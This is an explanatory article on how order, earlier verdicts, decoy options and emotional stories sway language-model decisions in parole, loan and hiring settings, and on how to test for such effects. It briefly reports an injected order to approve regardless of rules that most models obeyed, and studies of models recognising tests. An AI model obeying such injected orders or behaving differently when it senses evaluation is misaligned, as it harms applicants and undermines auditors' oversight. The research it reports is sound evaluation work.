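Numerical ratings can show changes too small to alter a yes-or-no decision. For example, the sentence about lunch might lower a prisoner's rating for parole suitability from 9 to 8 out of 10 without changing the decision. But ratings are noisy. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated the same responses ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale.

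When ratings bunch together, their average is a poor guide to decisions. Suppose the board grants parole at 7 or above, and the sentence lowers the rating by one point for a tenth of the prisoners. The average falls by only 0.1, but the parole rate falls by 10 percentage points if those prisoners all started at 7, and doesn't change if they all started at 9. A researcher who uses ratings should fix the threshold in advance and report the resulting decisions as well as the ratings.

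## How does order change decisions, and how is it controlled?

A model can reach a different decision when the prompt contains the same facts in a different order. Researchers use the term "order effect" for several problems that call for different controls:

| What changes | Parole example |
|---|---|
| Order of the evidence within a case | The offence comes before or after the report of good behaviour |
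| Position of the options | The prompt asks for "grant or deny" or for "deny or grant" |
| Order of the cases in one conversation | The same request follows five refusals or five grants |
| Presence of other options | The board can release only one of two prisoners, and a third, weaker candidate joins the list |

All of these effects can arise from the way a model processes text. Most language models represent each token using only that token and the ones before it. If the report of good behaviour follows the offence, the model processes the report in light of the offence, but not the other way round. The answer comes last and can draw on everything, but the model may give some parts of the text more weight than others. An option may gain from its place in a list or from its label, such as "A". In a long conversation, the model computes each new verdict from text that includes the earlier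 cases and its own verdicts on them. A third candidate may make one of the others look better by comparison.

### Evidence order in six criminal cases

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of evidence order with six real criminal cases from Polish courts, which they simplified and translated into English. Each case began with the charges, followed by one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, in either order. The model then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, it also gave a rating after the first passage.

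Every trial was a fresh conversation, with the case, the order and the number of ratings chosen at random. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, under four sets of general instructions, with 720 trials for each model and set. They compared the results under the plainest instructions with 715 ratings from an earlier experiment in Poland, whose participants included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. The average final ratings were:

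| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Evidence had more effect on both the models and people when it came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the difference was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2.

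The intermediate rating made people respond more strongly to the evidence they read last, so their final ratings fell when the exonerating evidence came last and rose when the incriminating evidence did. It raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating evidence came last.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have anchored on their own earlier rating. That could explain why GPT-4o's rating rose when the exonerating evidence came last, because its first rating followed the incriminating evidence and was presumably high. But in the other order the first rating was presumably low, so anchoring should have lowered the final rating. The extra step may itself have affected the final rating. The researchers propose replacing the intermediate rating with a question unrelated to guilt, which would test this.

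The other three sets of instructions told the model to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. None removed the effect of order. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points, and the other two made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. The legal-expert and justification instructions also made GPT-5.2 more sensitive to the intermediate rating.

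These instructions had little chance to work, because the prompt demanded only a number, so a model told to reason carefully could not write out its reasoning. The researchers deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning because it might have acted like another intermediate judgement, but a court or law firm would probably allow it.

The statistical tests treat the 720 trials as independent, although the trials used only six cases. The very small p-values are therefore strong evidence that order mattered in those cases, but much weaker evidence about criminal cases in general. The mix of cases also differed slightly between conditions, which affects the raw averages. This matters most for GPT-5.2's difference of 0.23, although its overall order effect remained clear after the researchers adjusted for the case.

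The order of evidence, such as the documents in a loan file, should not affect a decision based only on that evidence. But as Bessis and colleagues point out, later passages in ordinary writing often correct or update earlier ones. A model may have learned to read evidence the same way. Telling the model in every prompt that the order is random would remove this reason for order to matter.

Reversing the evidence also changes which passage is next to the question, so a different decision could result from the order or from closeness to the question. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding neutral text between the last passage and the question. If reversing the evidence then has a smaller effect, closeness probably caused part of the original effect.

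### Which option comes first

When a model chooses between two options, a researcher can run each pair in both orders. Suppose it chooses applicant X over applicant Y in 80% of runs when X comes first and in 50% when X comes second. If a is the first of these rates and b the second, then

preference for X = (a + b) / 2 − 1/2

preference for the first place = (a − b) / 2

Both formulas give 15 percentage points here. A researcher who tested only the first order would have seen 80% and attributed all of it to a preference for X. If the first applicant is always labeled "A", the second formula measures the combined effect of place and label. Separating the two effects requires more prompts, in which the first applicant is sometimes labeled "B".

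Averaging the two orders works for the group but not for each applicant. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs:

| Pairs | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in which X is clearly stronger | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 40 in which Y is clearly stronger | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 close pairs | 90% | 10% | 50% |

On average, the model chooses X in 58 pairs when X comes first and in 42 when X comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 50, which is correct because neither side is stronger overall. But in each close pair, whoever comes first has a 90% chance of getting the job. Choosing the order at random gives both applicants the same chance beforehand, as the Virginia judge's coin toss did for the two parents, but the outcome is just as arbitrary.

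A stricter rule accepts a winner only if the same option wins in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule with GPT-5.1 as the grader. In the close pairs above, the two orders would agree only 18% of the time, so most of those pairs would have no winner. Knowing which pairs have no winner is useful if the employer passes them to a person. But if a researcher drops them from the data, the remaining pairs are mostly easy ones, and the model looks more reliable than it is.

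Swapping the order also requires a new run, and the verdict could change between runs even if the order stayed the same. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both how often a verdict stays the same after a change such as a swap and how often it stays the same when the unchanged prompt is run again.

The largest recent comparison makes it possible to estimate both. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench, and ran most of them several times in each order. They set the temperature to zero and switched off or limited reasoning. These are six of the graders:

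| Grader | Average preference for one place (points) | Verdicts that flipped after a swap | Estimated flips between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 18.9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 11.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 3.5% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 18.1% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 | 9.5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 3.8% | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the share of runs that disagreed with the grader's own majority verdict and does not appear in the study. With three runs per pair, two runs disagree with each other about twice as often as one run disagrees with the majority.

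By this estimate, Kimi K2.5 reversed nearly one verdict in ten after a swap but would have reversed almost as many without one. The same goes for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3 8B hardly varied between runs, so nearly all of its flips came from the swap. MiniMax M2.7 had little preference for either position on average but still flipped more often after a swap than variation between runs would explain, possibly because the first position helped in some pairs and the second in others.

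The preference and flip columns are best read separately because MT-Bench allows ties, which the two measures may treat differently. Without ties, a preference of 19.2 points would require the same position to win in both orders in at least 38% of pairs, twice the flip rate in the table.

Harder questions made many graders less stable. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts and 25.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's, but only about 2% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two answers are close in quality. Earlier experiments with other irrelevant details found a similar pattern in close cases.

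A model can prefer the first position in one test and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), on 21 of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave the same model pairs of news summaries and found the opposite preference. GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 300 pairs, and in 273 of them it chose the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 795 pairs and chose the second position in all but one, although its preference in the study by Norman and colleagues was only 4.1 points. A bank therefore has to measure a model's position preference on its own task, because it can't correct for the preference using a figure from another test.

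### Many cases in one conversation

Organisations sometimes send many cases through one conversation to avoid repeating the instructions. This is the closest counterpart to a parole board session. The model cannot get hungry, but earlier cases and verdicts stay in its context and may affect later verdicts, an effect researchers call carry-over. For example, a run of weak requests might make an average one look strong, or a run of refusals might make another refusal more likely.

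*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tests whether the early documents in a batch affect how a model rates the relevance of later ones to a search. The later documents are the same in every comparison, but the early ones are either all irrelevant or all highly relevant. Any difference in the later ratings must therefore come from the early documents or from chance. A follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), also varies the batch length, with four or eight documents in each part.

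*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) similarly tested whether earlier questions and answers change a model's verdicts. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no answers on 63 items, judging whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared both in a fresh conversation and in conversations with 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

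The measured answer's rate changed by an average of 11 points after mostly "no" answers, 5 points after mostly "yes" answers and 10 points after an even split. Temkit describes the overall effect as a move towards "no". But under the paper's scoring formula, the negative score after mostly "no" answers means "no" became less common, and its worked examples show the same. The sizes of these changes are therefore more trustworthy than their stated direction.

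The history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, though some of those changes will be due to chance. About 7% of the answers were unreadable, and unreadable answers were more common in fresh conversations. The overall effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about what those answers would have been.

Temkit also ran a neutral control with two small models, replacing 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. On the code questions, the change fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a long conversation alone explains only part of the effect in these models. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50. When five one-sided verdicts were mixed into a longer conversation, their position made no clear difference.

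A further experiment repeated the scheduling problem of the parole study. Three models assessed 21 items in a single conversation, with the clearly good ones first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The rate of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. A model with no memory would have produced much the same pattern because the worst items came last, so the rise doesn't show that the models grew harsher. The verdicts differed from those in fresh conversations by only 1.5 points on average, which chance could easily explain. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the trend disappeared, but the verdicts differed from those in fresh conversations by about 12 points.

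In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) examined what happens inside a model when an earlier answer affects a later one. Each conversation asked two questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the model's first answer as "Yes" or "No", so the two versions differed by a single token, and measured how the probabilities for the second answer changed. The study covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

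At each step, a model holds a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Armstrong compared these numbers after "Yes" and after "No" and found a similar pattern of differences across topics. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the first answer's effect on the second in any model, while removing a random pattern left most of it. Later computation used the pattern in different ways, so the first answer could push the second in the same direction or the opposite one. In one small Qwen model, a new system prompt (the general instructions at the start) reversed how the model used the pattern.

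This shows that a single earlier word can be enough to cause carry-over, but not that the carry-over is a mistake. In the main version, the model played a randomly chosen adult answering a survey, and that person's first answer is a reasonable clue to the second. One prisoner's verdict is a much weaker clue to the next prisoner's.

Carry-over can also happen between separate conversations if an earlier decision stays in the record. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight AI graders score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 needed for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score" that was actually a random number below 4. Acceptance fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1, but did not clearly change for Llama 3.3 70B. In a further test, a warning to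 disregard the information did not reduce the effect on scores.

The graders had no information showing that the score was random. A failing mark from an earlier reviewer is normally some evidence about a text, so part of their reaction may have been reasonable. It is still a practical problem, because a system that feeds old scores into new assessments does not get independent second opinions.

### Fresh conversations, random order and Latin squares

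The simplest way to prevent carry-over is to start a new conversation for each case and leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. Separate requests can also help within a case. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring each quality of an essay in its own request halved the influence of a shared overall impression on the scores.

If an organisation will process cases in batches, the researcher has to test batches too. The difference between a case's results in a batch and in a fresh conversation measures the effect of the batch, if nothing else changes. But *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) points out that asking for all the ratings at once also turns the answer into a numbered list, and this format alone could lead a model to spread its ratings out.

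To measure the effect of position within a batch, the researcher has to vary the order. Suppose four parole requests have a 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% chance of success when each is judged in a fresh conversation, and each earlier case in a shared conversation lowers the chance by 4 points. If the requests always appear in that order, the parole rate falls from 60% at the first position to 18% at the fourth, but position causes only 12 points of that 42-point drop, and the other 30 come from differences between the requests.

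Random order solves this on average, but a small number of conversations can still be unbalanced by chance. A Latin square guarantees balance. It is a grid in which every case appears once in each row and once in each column. Here is one for the four requests, A to D:

| Conversation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
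| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each position now contains all four requests, so the 12-point fall in the average rates by position (45%, 41%, 37% and 33%) is the true effect of position. The averages for the four requests are 54%, 44%, 34% and 24%. Each is 6 points lower than in a fresh conversation, but the differences between the requests are correct.

Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would also balance the positions. But B would come straight after A in three of the four conversations, so anything that carried over from A would mostly affect B. In the square above, each request comes straight after every other request exactly once. This balances carry-over only from the previous case. Temkit found that older verdicts mattered as much as recent ones, which suggests that one square may not be enough and that a researcher should use several different ones.

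Rotation is also useful for options, because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Five options have 120 orders, but five rotations put each option in each place once. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses ten orders of this kind for the scores on a rating scale and compares them with ten random orders and with one fixed order repeated ten times.

A researcher with 200 requests could divide them at random into 50 groups of four and use a square for each group. The analysis should treat each group as a cluster, because requests that share a conversation can affect one another. However, balancing the order doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. If a request succeeds after A and fails after B, the researcher can use the average over both orders, but the prisoner gets a single verdict that depends on which request came before.

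### Adding an inferior candidate

Sometimes the other options in a list change a choice even when nobody should pick them. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The prompt asked for the best candidate for one of six jobs and said that two qualifications were equally important. For a nurse, the candidates had this much experience:

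| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy is worse than the target in both respects but is better than the competitor at patient care. Adding the decoy gives no new information about the other two, so it should not make the target more likely to get the job. However, people often choose the target more when such a decoy is added, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

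Both models showed the same effect. The target's chance of being chosen rose for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for every job except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. When the researchers changed the decoy's degree to match the target's, the effect appeared for that job too.

The researchers averaged over all six orders of the three candidates, so a preference for one position is unlikely to explain the result. For GPT-4 they drew 100 answers in each order, and for GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities directly. They also tried decoys that were worse than both of the other candidates. These decoys work as a neutral control. They had little effect, which suggests that the target gained from the comparison with the decoy and not merely from the presence of a third candidate.

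Each candidate's two qualifications always appeared in the same order, which may be why some choices between the target and the competitor were far from evenly split without the decoy. This cannot easily explain why choices changed when the decoy was added, since the order was the same in both conditions.

Neither a detailed warning about the effect, with an example, nor a rewritten description of the recruiter's role reliably reduced it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the effect by sending in a second, slightly worse CV under another name, and that an outdated CV left in a database could accidentally act as a decoy.

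An employer could remove duplicates and clearly inferior candidates before asking the model to choose, or have the model assess each candidate in a separate conversation. Separate assessments stop one candidate's CV from affecting another's score, but several candidates may then receive the same score. If the employer asks the model to compare the tied candidates directly, their order matters again.

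## How can a study show that a model is not swayed?

A detail may sway a model even if a study finds no significant shift. In the invented test on 200 close parole requests, the fall of 4 points was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval also included a fall of 8 points, which would mean 16 fewer prisoners getting parole. A smaller study would have had a wider interval, so someone who wanted to report "no significant effect" could do so by testing too few cases.

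### Fixing a margin in advance

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher chooses an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would count as negligible, and assumes that the true shift is at least that large until the data show otherwise. Suppose the parole board could tolerate a shift of up to 3 points either way. The researcher runs two tests, one to rule out a true shift of −3 or lower and the other to rule out a true shift of +3 or higher. The model passes if both are ruled out at the 5% level.

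An equivalent shortcut is to pass the model if the 90% confidence interval (the measured shift plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough because the true shift cannot be both too low and too high, so the risk of wrongly passing a model stays at 5%.

Here are the original study and two further invented ones, all with ten runs per prompt:

| Requests | Measured shift (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Inside the 3-point margin? |
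|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.0 | 2.4 | −7.9 to −0.1 | No |
| 200 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −4.5 to +3.3 | No |
| 2,000 | −0.6 | 0.75 | −1.8 to +0.6 | Yes |

The second study measured almost no shift and still failed, because 200 requests are too few. If the true shift is zero, a researcher needs about 1,070 requests for an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin, and about 2,400 with a 2-point margin.

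Whether a study finds equivalence can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would have passed, and notes that these margins only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence.

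*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its margin at 5 points and repeats the test with 3 and 7, so readers can see how much the choice matters. It justifies the 5 points by comparing them with a gap of 30 to 48 points between two groups of models. A parole board would instead need to base its margin on how many wrongly decided cases it could accept.

A shift can also be statistically significant but small enough to count as negligible. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, four of 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10. Because the test concerns the average shift, a model can pass even if large shifts in individual cases cancel out.

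### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

A value of 5 means that the data were five times as probable if the detail has no effect as if it has one. By convention, a value above 10 is strong evidence.

The second hypothesis has to specify which effects are plausible. For the parole study, one could assume that if the sentence has an effect, the true shift comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. For a measured shift d with standard error s, the formula is then

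BF₀₁ = √((s² + τ²) / s²) × exp(−(d² / 2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²)))

With τ set to 5 points, the three studies in the table give Bayes factors of 0.7, 2.3 and 4.9. The first is nearly uninformative, and the third favours no effect only moderately, even though that study easily passed the equivalence test. The equivalence test checks whether the shift is small, but the Bayes factor measures the evidence that it is exactly zero, which is hard to tell from a true shift of half a point.

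The choice of τ matters as much as the choice of margin. For the third study, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is 2.2 if τ is 2 points and 9.7 if τ is 10. Assuming larger effects raises the Bayes factor because a hypothesis that allows for large shifts gives less probability to a small one. Researchers should justify τ before they see the data and report the result for several values.

### Cases that could not have changed

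A model that refuses every request will show no shift. To guard against this, the researcher adds a positive control by changing a relevant fact that should change the decision, such as the prisoner's record, and checking that it does.

A model can pass that check and still have little room to move on most cases. Suppose the sentence about lunch multiplies the odds of parole by 0.6 for every prisoner:

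| Chance of parole at baseline | Chance with the sentence | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | −12.5 |
| 90% | 84.4% | −5.6 |
| 99% | 98.3% | −0.7 |
| 1% | 0.6% | −0.4 |

A study using only requests like those in the last two rows could pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, even though the same sentence would greatly harm prisoners with close cases. This is called a ceiling effect when the rate is near its maximum and a floor effect when it is near its minimum.

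A rating scale can also hide an effect if the ratings are already at the maximum. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to rate a fictional person's moral character out of 9, with ten runs per prompt. ChatGPT 5 Instant raised its rating of a student from 7.9 to 8.8 if a classmate had broken the student's iPad, though being a victim is no evidence of good character. In a second story, about a far more serious crime, it gave a woman 9.0 whether or not she was a victim. Her rating could not have gone any higher, so the second result doesn't show that the model ignored her being a victim.

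Borderline cases therefore belong in the test. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a loan applicant with a credit score of 688 where the minimum is 700, and debt payments of 39% of income where the maximum is 36%. The lender's rule is to review applicants with one marginal criterion and decline those who clearly fail two. This applicant narrowly fails two, so either review or denial is defensible. Putting a number close to a threshold is not enough to make a case borderline. Chun and Elkins gave models an applicant with a credit score of exactly 680, the minimum allowed, and other figures just within the limits. The applicant still clearly qualified, and the models approved the loan every time.

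Which cases are borderline also depends on the model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which models advised whether to break a contract. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it in 100% of runs, Gemini Pro in 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. A detail that encouraged breach could not have raised GPT-5's rate any further. A short pilot with each model will show which cases are borderline for it.

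The test should also include clear cases, because they make up much of a real caseload and some models change answers they had seemed certain of. Reporting clear and unclear cases separately keeps the results for one group from obscuring those for the other.

### Emotional appeals under strict rules

The most thorough attempt to show that models are not swayed is the study by Chun and Elkins, whose mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 where the rule required 680. They wrote nine such scenarios, three each about loans, grade appeals and emergency patients, and every scenario had one correct decision under its stated rules. Each appeared with three kinds of change:

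- an emotional story, at three levels of intensity and in either eloquent or broken prose
- neutral text whose length was within 10% of the story's
- a change to a relevant fact, such as raising the credit score from 672 to 700, which should turn the refusal into an approval.

The eight models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They returned 16,564 valid answers, with 20 runs per prompt.

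The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 points lower with emotional stories than with neutral text (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Chun and Elkins express this as a Cohen's h of 0.003. For two rates p₁ and p₂,

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. At the study's average approval rate of about 35%, an h of 0.003 is roughly a seventh of a percentage point. More intense stories did not have larger effects.

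Only Mistral-7B showed a significant shift, a fall of 2.6 points. But it also gave 63 fewer valid answers with neutral text than with emotional text, and the researchers calculate that this difference could account for a shift of up to 5.8 points.

The average shift is well within the study's margin of 3 points. Chun and Elkins base that margin on differences tolerated in practice, including gaps of 4 to 5 points in loan approval rates and disagreement between triage nurses on about 5% of patients. The comparison with nurses is questionable because nurses who disagree at random do not disadvantage any particular kind of patient, whereas a 3-point shift would always favour patients with the same kind of story.

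The conclusion holds for scenarios of this kind even if we treat the nine scenario averages as the whole sample. Those averages run from −3.1 to +0.4 points, with a mean of −0.4 and a 90% interval of about −1.1 to +0.3. This check matters because counting thousands of answers to only nine scenarios could make the original interval look too precise.

The Bayes factor of 18.7 assumes that any effect on models would be about the size found in people. It rises from 6.2 to 62.5 as the assumed typical effect grows from an h of 0.1 to 1.0. The researchers also report a figure of 120, which deserves less weight because it mostly reflects the sample size. It comes from an approximation that approaches the square root of the number of answers when two conditions barely differ, and the square root of the 14,618 answers analyzed is 121. The approximation also treats all those answers as independent.

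In the positive control, the researchers changed a relevant fact, and the models gave the correct new decision 82.2% of the time. The rate was 97% to 100% in the financial and medical scenarios, but only 44.1% and 55.3% in two of the grade appeals. A zero shift in those two appeals is weak evidence that the models were not swayed, because they often failed to respond properly even to proof. The control also tests for a much larger change than the one under study. Raising a score from 672 to 700 should move approvals from 0% to 100%, and a model that passes this check doesn't show that the test could detect a shift of 3 percentage points. A better control would add a weaker relevant fact that should move the rate slightly.

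### Removing the safeguards

The original prompts labelled the story as inadmissible and told the models to ignore it, so the result could simply show that models follow instructions. Chun and Elkins answer this with ablations, which are repeats of an experiment with one part removed or changed. These are the main ones:

| Change to the experiment | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | −0.1 | −2.3 to +2.1 |
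| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rule against stories, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answers in free text | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
| Unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723 | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |
| More persuasive stories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |

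None of these shifts is significant, but by their own standard the researchers go too far in describing nearly all of them as practically zero. Of the 12 experiments they summarise, including the main one, only three have 95% intervals inside the 3-point margin, and a fourth would pass with a 90% interval. The others are inconclusive. The third row matters most because real files often include an applicant's story among the facts, with no rule against using it. In that row, the data are consistent with a shift of almost 6 points.

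In another experiment, the researchers inserted a direct order to approve regardless of the rules. Approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted. Irrelevant text could therefore change the other seven models' decisions, but the emotional stories did not.

The clearest warning comes from a grade appeal in which the student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rule required "substantial progress". An emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average (−1.5 to +17.9), by 36.8 points for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 50 points for Llama-3-8B. Chun and Elkins treat this as a lead for further research because they made many comparisons. That caution is fair for the average, but 50 points is about three standard errors even with only 20 runs per prompt. A result that large would be surprising by chance, even as the largest of 24 (eight models on three ambiguous scenarios).

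They later added five immigration scenarios, on topics such as asylum deadlines and how long citizenship applicants must have spent in the country. Across 14,183 answers, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points (+0.4 to +1.1), which is detectable but well inside the 3-point margin. For Llama-3-8B, however, approvals rose by 6.1 points (+3.2 to +8.7), and that whole range is outside the margin. For anyone planning to use that model, its own result is a better guide than the average.

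### A hundred times steadier than people?

Chun and Elkins compare their h of 0.003 with values of 0.3 to 0.8 from research on people, and conclude that models are about a hundred times less sensitive to emotional framing than people are. The human values all come from other experiments, many of them about choosing between risky options described in different ways.

The closest human parallel is research on jurors told to disregard evidence they have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such evidence reliably affected verdicts despite the instruction. But inadmissible evidence often suggests that a defendant is guilty, and jurors have to judge what counts as reasonable doubt. A sad story has no bearing on whether 672 is less than 680,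 so a loan officer given the same rule might refuse the mortgage just as consistently as a model.

The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is barely distinguishable from zero. If the true effect were at the far end of the main confidence interval, a fall of 1.7 points, h would be about 0.036, and the lower human figure would be only about eight times as large. In the ambiguous grade appeal, the measured shift gives an h of about 0.19, not far below the human range, though this estimate is very uncertain.

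In reply to such objections, Chun and Elkins point out that jurors had explicit instructions too, and that the models stayed steady even without instructions. They add that most institutional decisions are clear-cut, and they limit their claim to tasks with explicit rules. Within that limit, the evidence for a very small average effect is good. It does not support a ratio between the size of the effect in models and in people. Chun and Elkins call a human study on the same scenarios the most important next step.

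When a decision involves discretion, some models have shown effects about as large as those found in people. Liu asked models to set damages in an employment case and varied only the prestige of the company. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded about three times as much against the prestigious company, the same ratio as in the human research Liu used for comparison. The other four models awarded 1.6 to 2.1 times as much. These figures are rough because Liu tested only one case, with ten runs per prompt. A richer company may also legitimately face higher damages.

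Studies that give people and models the same cases allow a better comparison. Posner and Saran found that sympathy did not sway GPT-4o in the appeal where it seemed to sway judges, and Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports that models' prison sentences in two fictional cases also varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. But low variation does not show that irrelevant details don't sway a model, and repeated runs of one model are more like one judge deciding the same case many times than like 123 judges.

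### From the test to real use

Even a convincing null result applies only to the prompts and models in the study. Chun and Elkins used short, orderly prompts in English, each with a single question and answer. Real files are longer and contain repetition, errors and several people's comments, and a model that ignores one labelled story may not ignore the same story spread over ten pages. Hiring tests that use very simple prompts raise similar doubts. Small effects can also build up if a model's output becomes part of its next prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that its own limits do not cover this build-up.

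The results also may not hold for newer models. None of the eight models tested is among the strongest available in December 2026, and a provider can change how a model responds to emotional appeals without changing its ability to compare two numbers. Repeating the test is cheap, since the main experiment cost $5.35.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

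This measures what models can do when asked. It doesn't show that they do it unprompted or act differently as a result. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests.

Both prompts in a paired study may look equally artificial, so recognizing a test would not by itself create or hide a shift in the model's decisions. It could hide a shift if a model that recognized a test of bias became more likely to ignore the emotional story. A neat case with an obviously irrelevant plea for sympathy might prompt that recognition. One check is to ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely each prompt is to be a test, and then see whether the shift is larger for the prompts it rates least likely to be tests.

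A bank can get closer to real conditions by testing on its own incoming applications. It would send each one to the model twice, once unchanged and once with the irrelevant passage replaced by neutral text, and act only on the answer to the unchanged version. The test would then closely match normal use, because the bank would be testing the model version it already uses, on prompts as long and messy as usual.

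## Does changing a person's group reveal unfair treatment?

Fairness audits use the same paired comparison, but they change a detail about who the applicant is. A model receives the same job or loan application twice, with only the applicant's name, gender, age or ethnicity changed.

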